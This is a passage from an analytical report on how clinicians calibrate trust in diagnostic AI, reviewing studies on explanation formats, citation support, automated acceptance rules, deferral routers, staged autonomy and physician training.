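Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists repeated the AI's wrong diagnosis in 30% of assessments when they saw its reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when they saw little or no explanation. The reasoning seems to have made them more willing to accept right answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones.

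They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). Had they been checking the steps, a faulty one should have made them hesitate. They may instead have compared the AI's conclusion with their own diagnosis and paid less attention to its reasoning. The researchers did not record a first answer without AI, so it is unclear how many of the matching diagnoses the AI had influenced. The study also included few AI errors, with four wrong cases when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning and five when it gave only the diagnosis, and these were not necessarily the same cases.

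Other research suggests that a written explanation can persuade even when it is flawed. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

### When the format changes trust but not accuracy

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, varied the reliability of a conversational AI and the format of its explanations. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung lesions that could be cancer, tuberculosis or inflammation. They had up to 90 seconds to read each case, then saw the AI's diagnosis, explained with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Each physician used all four formats with both a more and a less reliable version of the AI, for a total of 40 cases.

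| Format | Accuracy | Time per case | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 |

Physicians' trust in the AI was more than a point lower when its explanations were in a table than when they were in highlighted text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The AI's reliability affected both. Accuracy was 97.5% with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, and trust was 4.66 and 2.72, respectively. So the physicians did notice that the less reliable AI was worse, and they also took 14 seconds longer per case with it.

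The explanations may have been unable to improve accuracy because the physicians chose from three options and were nearly always right. Every format also included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of them was better than no explanation. It does show that a designer can change trust considerably by rearranging the same information. If a hospital chose its software by asking physicians which explanation they trusted most, it would pick highlighted text, the format most of them already knew, with no evidence that it improved their diagnoses.

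### Citations that seem to support the answer

If a cited source is real, it offers a more promising check because it exists independently of the AI. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested references that models supplied on questions about neurological intensive care. More than half contained an error, and more than a quarter did not match any real publication. Many of the invented references had plausible authors, journals and page numbers, so a clinician could not tell they were fake without looking them up.

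Developers can largely prevent AI from citing sources that don't exist by having it search a collection of real documents before it answers. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, the share of answers with traceable citations rose from 0% to between 51% and 89% when models could search clinical guidelines. But a real source may still not support the AI's answer.

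Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians use the sources an AI cites. Their system, CORA, answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and rated whether each cited passage contained enough information to support it. They then kept or changed their own answer.

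Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, while 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

Overall, the physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right (RAIR), and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong (RSR). These rates add up to 129%, compared with 100% for random switching and 96% for the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues.

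Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Measure | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR: switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| RSR: kept own right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no citation seemed to support it, they did so in 2 of 25. (The remaining 6 of the 23 lost answers are odd: the counts imply that the physician and CORA had both been right, and the physician then changed to a wrong answer.)

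Only 48 decisions involved a physician who had been right and then received wrong advice. The true value behind the 34.8% could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 53%, and behind the 92.0% from about 79% to 100%. These ranges are far enough apart that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

It is harder to tell whether the citations caused the difference, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomize citation support. The physicians rated it themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the cited passages more generously, so her rating could partly be a result of her change of mind rather than its cause. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others, regardless of their sources. The overall gain in accuracy can't be attributed to citations either, because no group saw CORA's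 answers without them. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

Some evidence suggests that citations can persuade just by being there. In an experiment cited by Chanda and colleagues, non-experts reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers had citations, even randomly selected ones. In their own study, physicians had to rate every passage before they could change their answer, and the relevant sentences were already highlighted. A clinician in a hurry would probably read the sources less carefully, or not open them.

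In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, expert physicians assessed answers to complex medical questions. Their satisfaction with an answer was unrelated to the objective quality of its citations, so professional experience does not seem to ensure that clinicians take citation quality into account.

### Was following the citations a mistake?

An RSR of 34.8% is less alarming than it looks, because RSR is based on outcomes that physicians could not know when they made their decisions. When only the physician or only CORA was right, and a citation seemed to support CORA, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). Most physicians who gave up a right answer in this situation therefore made a reasonable decision, even though it led to a wrong answer.

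CORA was also right more often than the physicians when no citation seemed to support it, though by a smaller margin. It was right in 50 of those 75 cases, but physicians switched to its answer in only 17 of the 50. Across both groups, they missed 61 chances to correct a mistake and abandoned 17 right answers after wrong advice. By these counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so the physicians would have done better by copying every answer than by judging for themselves.

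That comparison favors the AI, as in other trials with written cases, because the physicians had no patient to examine. The researchers also used only questions for which the system rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, less than half of the original set. The citations for the remaining questions would probably have been weaker, and it is unknown whether physicians would have noticed.

### The case for explanations and the case against

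Supporters argue that explanations let clinicians check an AI's answer instead of accepting or rejecting it blindly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. Finding out whether a maze has a way through takes a long time, but if an AI draws a path, a person can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. The person can then accept the good paths and spend time only on the mazes where the AI failed. Together, they can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

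Fok and Weld listed 29 experiments on AI advice, most of them outside medicine. In all five experiments where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had achieved the same. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were known.

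The counterargument is that most medical explanations are unlike a path through a maze. An AI might correctly describe a nodule's spiky edge but mistake a harmless scar for cancer. A radiologist who checks the edge finds the description accurate and trusts the wrong answer more. An AI can also give a bad reason for a correct diagnosis, and a clinician who spots the flaw may then reject the diagnosis. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews clinical research and concludes that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

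Consistency can also persuade. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people who were not clinicians judged the prices of used cars with an AI that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. Participants followed the AI more when they could see that its two assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was no reason to rely on it more. A physician who sees three citations for one diagnosis might likewise count them as three reasons, even if all three only describe the disease and give no evidence that the patient has it.

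Some argue that clinicians do not need explanations at all. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the view that accuracy and reliability matter most, and that clinicians satisfied with both do not need a detailed account of each output. Physicians already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. But high average accuracy, like a drug's average effect in a trial, only justifies following the AI by default and does not show which patients are exceptions.

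### What decides whether an explanation helps

Both sides can be right about different explanations. What matters is how much more often an explanation survives a clinician's check when the AI is right than when it is wrong. This is a likelihood ratio, like the one for an AI's flag on an X-ray:

likelihood ratio = P(explanation seems sound | AI is right) / P(explanation seems sound | AI is wrong)

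If the ratio is 1, right and wrong answers come with equally convincing explanations, so a clinician who trusts the AI more because of its explanations is making a mistake. In the maze, the ratio is very high because a drawn path that crosses no wall proves the answer is correct.

The CORA study provides enough data to calculate the ratio for its citations. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and a question counted as supported if at least two of them saw support in a cited passage. CORA's answer was right on 168 questions, of which 143 counted as supported, and wrong on 24, of which 11 did:

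ratio when a citation seems to support the answer = (143 / 168) / (11 / 24) = 1.9

ratio when none does = (25 / 168) / (13 / 24) = 0.27

Before a physician reads the citations, the probability that CORA's answer is right is 87.5%. A supportive citation raises this to 93%, while the lack of one lowers it to 66%. Citations are therefore more useful as a warning when support is missing than as reassurance when it is present. Physicians who treat a supportive passage as proof are misusing it, because nearly half of CORA's wrong answers had one.

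Better citations would raise the ratio mainly by failing more often to support the answer when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues think physicians had trouble telling a passage that establishes the answer from one that is only on the same subject. A passage on rosacea, for example, can be accurate and relevant without showing which subtype the patient has. They suggest that designers test systems that show this distinction on the screen, flag weak search results and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. They also propose an experiment that would settle the question of cause. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match the topic or contradict them, or with no passage.

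The ratio also depends on who is checking, since a clinician can only notice a false statement if she knows enough to doubt it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice. But explanations can also help experts less. In a study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, annotations on X-rays improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians, but did not measurably improve that of radiologists.

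Checking an AI's output takes effort as well as knowledge. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a system that charted a patient's risk over time and let them open the data behind each risk factor. Senior clinicians explored the data more and used it to challenge the AI, while junior clinicians mostly used the system to organize their own analysis. With the system, clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

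## Rules that decide when an AI diagnosis is accepted

Clinicians who see an AI's confidence or its reasons must decide how much weight to give that information, and in many experiments they gave it too much or too little. A hospital could instead set a written rule in advance, such as accepting every output above a certain confidence and sending all other cases to a clinician. Researchers have proposed several such rules but have tested most of them only on old records, with no clinician using the rule.

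### A score with three thresholds

Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, turned confidence and transparency into a formula. They took 6,689 cases of cardiovascular disease from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. Qwen 2.5, a general-purpose language model, wrote a diagnosis for each case and stated its confidence. It also rated how clearly it could explain the diagnosis, as low, moderate or high, and this self-rating is what the researchers mean by transparency. Each diagnosis then received a score:

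score = *w_c* × confidence + *w_s* × similarity + *w_l* × length

- Confidence is the model's own figure, rescaled to lie between 0.5 and 1.0. The rule rejects any answer with a stated confidence below 70%.
- Similarity is how close the model's diagnosis is in meaning to the diagnosis in the patient's record, with a minimum of 0.10.
- Length is 1.0 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for any other, which discourages vague or rambling answers.

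The rule overrides the AI if the score is below a threshold. The weights and the threshold depend on the self-rated transparency. The last column of the table gives the score for a diagnosis with confidence 0.90, similarity 0.10 and length score 1.0.

| Transparency | *w_c* | *w_s* | *w_l* | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.68, accepted |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.67, accepted |
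| Low | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.51, overridden |

Under high transparency, for instance, the score is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.68. A similarity of 0.10 means that the diagnosis has almost nothing in common with the recorded one, yet the rule accepts it unless the model rates its own explanation as poor. Confidence and length alone contribute 0.65, which is above the threshold of 0.55, so a high self-rating makes up for low similarity in this example, although Yu and colleagues say that it cannot.

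### Overrides without clinicians

The rule overrode 33.29% of the diagnoses (2,227 of 6,689), down from 87.64% with the first settings the researchers tried. The override rate fell steeply as the model's stated confidence rose.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 70–79% | 148 | 99.3% |
| 80–89% | 4,243 | 48.1% |
| 90–99% | 2,298 | 1.7% |

The paper's override rate of 1.7% for the top group is correct, but the count of 390 overrides in its text is wrong, since 390 of 2,298 would be 17%. The other two groups had 147 and 2,040 of the 2,227 overrides, which leaves 40 for the top group, or 1.7% of 2,298. By self-rated transparency, the override rate was 73.9% for low, 49.3% for moderate and 14.9% for high.

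The formula, rather than clinicians, made all 6,689 decisions to accept or reject a diagnosis. It includes confidence as a term and sets a higher threshold when transparency is low, so we should expect confident, well-explained diagnoses to pass more often. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe these results as "near-complete clinical acceptance" of high-confidence diagnoses and as clinicians' skepticism toward unexplained ones. The paper's statistical tests confirm that the formula works roughly as its designers intended, but they do not show whether a doctor would trust the output.

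The fall in the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29% has a similar explanation. The researchers began with conservative thresholds and adjusted the settings until the rule overrode fewer diagnoses. Anyone can lower an override rate this way, and a threshold of zero would reduce it to 0%. They say they penalized accepting wrong diagnoses more heavily than unnecessary overrides during tuning. They mention a development set for the tuning but report results only for the full 6,689 cases.

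The paper does not report how many of the 4,462 accepted diagnoses were right, so readers cannot tell how well its rule screens out wrong ones. If the model was right in 70% of all cases, a rule that accepted 4,462 diagnoses at random would let through about 1,340 wrong ones, while a perfect rule with the same override rate would let through none.

A hospital could not use the rule in any case, because similarity compares the AI's diagnosis with the recorded one, which doesn't exist while a doctor is still trying to diagnose the patient. The model also seems to have had information it would lack at the bedside. Its instructions were to weigh the evidence in the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay and which usually names the diagnosis.

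If a hospital left similarity out and kept the other settings, the rule would become very crude. With a length score of 1.0, it would accept a diagnosis with high transparency at a confidence of 0.70 or more, and one with moderate transparency at 0.92 or more. It would never accept one with low transparency, since the highest possible score would be 0.50. The decision would depend almost entirely on how a language model rates itself, and such models often state almost the same confidence when they are wrong as when they are right.

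The hospital could instead compare the AI's diagnosis with the doctor's provisional one. This rule would favor the AI's diagnosis when the two matched and tend to override it when it could have corrected the doctor.

### The case for an auditable rule

Yu and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and name several limits. The model rated its own transparency, and no expert checked the ratings. All the data came from old records of heart patients in one database. A complex score might also be too slow for a busy ward. They plan to compare the rule's overrides with those of physicians, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

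Their argument for an explicit rule does not depend on these results. A hospital can write the rule down, number each version and log the confidence, explanation, similarity, threshold and decision for every patient. If a diagnosis later proves wrong, investigators can see why the system accepted it. Raising the threshold when the explanation is weak is also a cautious default. The researchers add that changing the threshold changes the risk to patients, so a hospital should test each change before release and monitor it afterwards, as it would any other change to a medical device.

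The worked example above unintentionally supports this argument. Because the weights are public, anyone can calculate that a high self-rating lets an unsupported diagnosis through, whereas nobody can inspect a clinician's intuition this way. However, the published rule is not complete enough to audit fully. If a stated confidence of 80% entered the formula as 0.80, a diagnosis with high transparency would score at least 0.57 and always pass. But the rule overrode 42.3% of the high-transparency diagnoses with a confidence of 80–89%. Either the rescaling of confidence explains this, or the rule rejects diagnoses below the minimum similarity outright. The paper doesn't explain either step in enough detail to tell.

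### Learning whose answer to follow

A rule can also learn its settings from results. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, used a type of algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options, receives a reward for its choice and adjusts. ("Contextual" means that it takes the details of each case into account, and "bandit" comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine.) Applied to diagnosis, their method works as follows:

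1. The clinician makes a diagnosis, sees the AI's and settles on a final answer.
2. The algorithm takes in the details of the case together with all three answers, and estimates which diagnosis is most likely to earn a reward.
3. It marks each of the three answers as one to trust if it matches this estimate, and as one to distrust if it does not.
4. Once the result is known, the algorithm updates its estimates for future cases.

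One of the three versions they tried, LinUCB, picks the answer with the highest sum of two parts:

estimated reward + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus is large when the algorithm has data on few similar cases, so it sometimes picks an answer that does not currently look best in order to learn more. The method was invented for recommending news articles on websites, where this is harmless. In a clinic, it would mean recommending a diagnosis partly to gather data for the algorithm.

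Henrique and Santos measure miscalibrated trust as the reward that a team has lost:

trust calibration distance = highest possible reward − reward earned

A distance of zero means the team always ended up with the best answer. In this report's terms, the distance measures reliance, and the researchers say they treat reliance as a stand-in for trust.

They tested the method on data from three earlier experiments, in which people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, estimated whether released defendants would break the terms of their release, or diagnosed growths in the bowel. The bowel data, the only medical set, come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), in which 21 endoscopists judged 504 colonoscopy videos before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Each of the 8,619 diagnoses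 earned a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong. The shares in the last column are calculated from these points.

| Source of the diagnosis | Points | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist alone | 5,229 | 80.3% |
| AI alone | 6,303 | 86.6% |
| Endoscopist with AI | 5,979 | 84.7% |
| Bandit, decision tree | 4,380 | 75.4% |
| Bandit, LinUCB | 6,887 | 90.0% |
| Bandit, neural network | 7,858 | 95.6% |

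In the colonoscopy data, the endoscopists with AI had a trust calibration distance of 2,640 points (8,619 − 5,979), and the neural network reduced it to 761. The network earned 25% more points than the AI alone and 31% more than the endoscopists with AI. Across the three data sources, Henrique and Santos report reward gains of 10 to 38%. The 38% appears to be the gain over the AI alone in one group of the speed-dating data.

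These gains probably exaggerate how much the method would help a clinician. The best version differed between the three data sources, and the researchers identified it after seeing the results. A hospital that had chosen the decision tree would have got worse diagnoses than its endoscopists made without AI.

The neural network may also have learned to recognize growths it had seen before, rather than whom to trust. Each growth came up about 17 times, judged by different endoscopists, and the network's inputs included the AI's confidence, which could help identify a repeated growth. The speed-dating results strengthen this suspicion. In one experiment LinUCB was right more than 98% of the time, while people with AI advice were right about two thirds of the time. Surely no method could predict so accurately whether two strangers will want to meet again, unless the same pairs kept coming up.

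The distance also includes cases where the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong, which no change in trust could prevent. If their errors were independent, this would happen in 2.6% of cases (19.7% × 13.4%), but it probably happens more often in practice. The algorithm can still get such a case right by choosing the diagnosis that neither proposed, so it does more than decide which of the two to trust.

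No endoscopist saw the algorithm's advice, so it is unknown whether anyone would follow it. Henrique and Santos also acknowledge that their method assumes immediate and accurate feedback on each decision. After a colonoscopy, that would require a laboratory result for every growth, including those the endoscopist left in place.

### Sending each case to the AI or to a clinician

The rules described so far still leave the clinician looking at every case. A routing system decides who looks at it in the first place. For a case *x*, the simplest version sends it to a clinician if

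P(clinician right | *x*) − P(AI right | *x*) > *c*

where *c* is the cost of the clinician's time, expressed as the gain in accuracy that would justify it. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 95% of large lung nodules and 65% of faint ones, while the radiologist is right on 75% of both. If *c* is 5 percentage points, the AI reads the large nodules and the radiologist the faint ones. If her time is so scarce that *c* is 15 points, the AI reads them all.

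Computer scientists call this approach "learning to defer", because the system learns the two probabilities from past cases. A plain confidence threshold instead hands over every case where the AI's confidence is low, even when the clinician would do worse. It also fails when the AI is wrong with high confidence. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, found that their AI made many such errors when predicting which other diseases patients had. This made sorting cases by uncertainty unusable, but a router that also learned from past errors raised the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, by 17%.

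The best-known router is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. It learns from past cases whether the AI is more or less reliable than clinicians at a given confidence score. On a large set of old UK mammograms, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers. Google DeepMind calls the test settings hypothetical, since CoDoC did not decide any patient's care.

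Routing works best when clinicians and the AI are good at different things. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, found that radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the AI was better at recognizing early scarring. Its router reduced the number of patients whose scans needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%. Other routers choose among several people. *MPD²-Router* (2026) does this for glaucoma, based on which expert is suited to the case and what the referral costs.

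Agarwal and colleagues advised hospitals to divide X-rays between radiologists and the AI instead of having them work together. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested this idea on the 324 chest X-rays from Agarwal and colleagues' research. They compared a router that could assign each X-ray to the AI or a radiologist with one that could also assign it to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

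| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI | 92.3% |
| Router with two options | 92.0% |
| Router with three options | 97.5% |

Dividing cases between radiologists and the AI helped only when the router could also decide when to show a radiologist the AI's output. It then sent 38% of cases to a radiologist, with or without that output, and left the rest to the AI.

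The jump to 97.5% is hard to explain. The best router did just as well when its only input was the finding in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. So it had learned which kind of reader to use for each finding, not which patients were difficult. But if the best reader differs so much between findings, the router with two options should have gained something too. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in a small dataset. They also had to pool the radiologists' answers for each image, because different radiologists had read different images, so the pooled answers don't represent any one radiologist to whom a hospital could send cases. The router with three options again did best on two larger sets of X-rays, but there the researchers had used AI to simulate the radiologists' answers.

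Tests on old cases also assume that clinicians treat a case handed over by an AI as they would have without the AI. This did not fully hold in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on hidden scores, where clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time when the AI deferred to them, compared with 31% when no AI was involved. They also rated the deferred cases as slightly harder. The effect may be smaller when a router hands over the whole case instead of hiding some of the scores. One partial remedy is to hand over reasons as well. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a language model that, when it defers an uncertain case, also writes the clinician a short guide to the main points for and against the diagnosis.

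### Routing in breast screening

Breast screening already uses a form of routing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a study of more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. The AI marked mammograms it was confident were normal, warned radiologists about those it was confident were suspicious, and showed no prediction for the rest. Screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than screening without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

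This is much stronger evidence than a replay of old cases, because the radiologists were making real decisions. But the study did not assign women to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. Radiologists also still read the mammograms that the AI marked as normal, so the results support using an AI to sort and to warn, but do not directly show what would happen if nobody read those mammograms.

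In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received European clearance for an AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026). Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms turn out to be normal, and it attributes the system's safety less to the AI itself than to a layer of checks around it.

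For the mammograms such a system closes, the hospital or screening program, rather than a radiologist, decides how much to trust the AI when it chooses the threshold for "clearly normal". Spot checks will not help much in judging that threshold. If one in 5,000 of the mammograms that the AI closes contains a visible cancer, a radiologist who rereads 1,000 of them at random will find no cancers about four times out of five. To learn whether the threshold is right, the program has to follow all the women and count the cancers that appear before their next screening.

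### Autonomy in stages

A hospital can set general rules for what the AI may do and extend those permissions as evidence accumulates, rather than deciding case by case. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose three stages in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*. In the first, the AI only watches for discrepancies and raises alerts. In the second, it makes recommendations, all of which a person can review. In the third, it may act directly, but only in narrowly defined situations and under continued supervision. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) adapts a similar scale from self-driving cars and surgical robots. At its top level, the AI runs the whole process, from checking the image to scheduling the follow-up, and calls in a human only for exceptions.

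A scale of this kind becomes a rule only when someone specifies what moves an AI up or down. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for AI agents in general, moves an AI up in a particular skill only if it has shown competence in that skill and a person has authorized the change, but moves it down automatically as soon as its quality falls. *ClinGuard* (2026) applies the same caution to hospitals by granting autonomy separately for each type of task, version of the care pathway and hospital unit, and by using a "circuit breaker" to reduce autonomy when monitoring finds, for example, too large a gap between groups of patients.

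Granting autonomy this narrowly makes sense because an AI that is reliable on one ward may not be on another, but it requires a lot of evidence. To be 95% sure that an AI's error rate is below 1%, a hospital needs about 300 checked cases in a row without an error. Checking five tasks on each of four wards would take about 6,000 cases, and the hospital would have to start the count again for a new version of the pathway.

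The decision to give an AI more autonomy should depend on the kind of evidence as much as the amount. Zabolotnii and colleagues list more than a dozen measures that a hospital could track, including the AI's calibration error, the time reviewers spend per case and the share of outputs they change. They set no thresholds and have not tested the scheme. Promoting an AI when reviewers change few of its outputs could be dangerous, because they also change fewer when they stop checking. The AI would then gain autonomy just as supervision was failing. A hospital can guard against this by basing promotion only on cases where the hospital has established the diagnosis independently of the reviewers' decisions.

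### Which rules learn from experience

Researchers often call such rules "dynamic", which can mean either that a rule treats different cases differently or that it changes as results come in.

| Rule | Differs between cases | Changes as results come in |
|---|---|---|
| Score of Yu and colleagues | Yes | No, unless someone retunes it |
| Bandit of Henrique and Santos | Yes | Yes, after every case with a known result |
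| CoDoC | Yes | No, it learns once from past cases |
| Best router of Sun and colleagues | Only between types of finding | No, it learns once from past cases |
| Staged autonomy | Only between tasks or settings | Yes, when monitoring or a review prompts it |

By this test, the "dynamic framework" of Yu and colleagues does not learn. It would keep giving the same diagnosis the same score even if that diagnosis had been wrong a thousand times. Yu and colleagues leave adaptation to clinicians' feedback for future work.

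A fixed rule can go out of date quickly. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes an evaluation of Google's mammography AI, first on 115,973 old mammograms from five UK screening services and then on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, where it ran without influencing care. The AI had done well on the old mammograms, but the new ones differed enough that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold. A hospital using the original threshold to decide which women needed a radiologist would have referred the wrong number.

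Continuous learning creates the opposite problem. Yu and colleagues argue that every change to an acceptance rule needs testing before release, and an algorithm that changes after each patient cannot meet that requirement. A hospital could avoid both problems by collecting results continuously but changing the rule only at fixed dates, after testing the new version on recent cases with confirmed diagnoses.

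## Training clinicians and changing the order of reading

Acceptance rules act on the AI's output, but a hospital can also change how clinicians use it. The simplest way is to ask them whether they think the AI is right about each patient. The hospital can also train them to catch the AI's errors, or have them make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

### Asking physicians to judge the AI

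Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ran an early direct test at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. Twenty physicians read 20 written cases based on real patients. Each patient had described their symptoms on a tablet to AI Monshin, a system that asks about 20 questions, summarizes the history and lists ten possible diagnoses. The physicians had three minutes per case to read the history and the list and write down one to three diagnoses. Ten of them were also asked whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the AI's list, a step the researchers called "trust calibration". The list contained the right diagnosis in 10 of the 20 cases.

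The physicians who had to judge the list diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. That difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 4. Sakamoto and colleagues partly blame the small sample, but this range already excludes the 15-point gain they had designed the study to detect. (They call the study quasi-experimental, although a computer assigned the physicians to the two groups at random.)

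The physicians' judgments of the list explain much of the result.

| Physician's judgment | Diagnosis was on the list | Diagnosis was not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| "It is on the list" | 87 | 64 |
| "It is not on the list" | 13 | 36 |

They trusted the list in 151 of 200 cases and were right to do so in 58% of those, little better than the 50% they would have achieved by trusting every list. Nobody had told them how accurate the AI was or whether their earlier answers had been right, so they had no basis for a better judgment. In an earlier drone simulation that inspired the study, the system warned people when they trusted it too much. A physician who correctly rejects the AI's list still has to find the diagnosis herself.

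Being asked to judge the lists may also have raised trust. At the end, the median estimate of the AI's accuracy was 72.5% in the group that judged the lists and 45% in the other group. With ten physicians in each group, this difference could also be due to chance.

Physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they judged the list correctly and 20.8% when they misjudged it, which gives the researchers some hope. But physicians may judge the list correctly because they already know the diagnosis. A physician who recognizes appendicitis only has to look for it on the list. For their next trial, Sakamoto and colleagues plan to tell physicians the AI's accuracy in advance and to have software warn those who trust it too much or too little. They also suggest asking a narrower question, such as which of the patient's findings do not fit a diagnosis on the list.

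### Twenty hours of training

Training might give clinicians the knowledge those physicians lacked. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The researchers left one group's recommendations unchanged and planted errors in three of the other group's six. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

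Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The share of cases in which the leading diagnosis was right was 18 points lower in the group given the errors. These figures average all six cases, but both groups received sound recommendations in three of them. If the errors did no harm on those three, they lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the other three.

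So the AI's errors still affected physicians who had 20 hours of training. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

The same gap weakens a more favorable result. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, physicians who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who could not, and took no longer. The paper concludes that AI education is critical, but both groups had received it, so the trial measured the benefit of having the model. In the earlier US trial by Goh and colleagues, giving physicians GPT-4 without such training made no significant difference, which could suggest that training helps. But the US physicians scored about 74% without AI, so they had much less room to improve.

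A shorter course also left medical students open to bad advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students attended a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did. Hayden and colleagues infer that students could not tell helpful from harmful influence. However, the students rated only how much the AI had influenced them, so their ratings do not show whether they suspected it had misled them.

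### Training with a warning on each case

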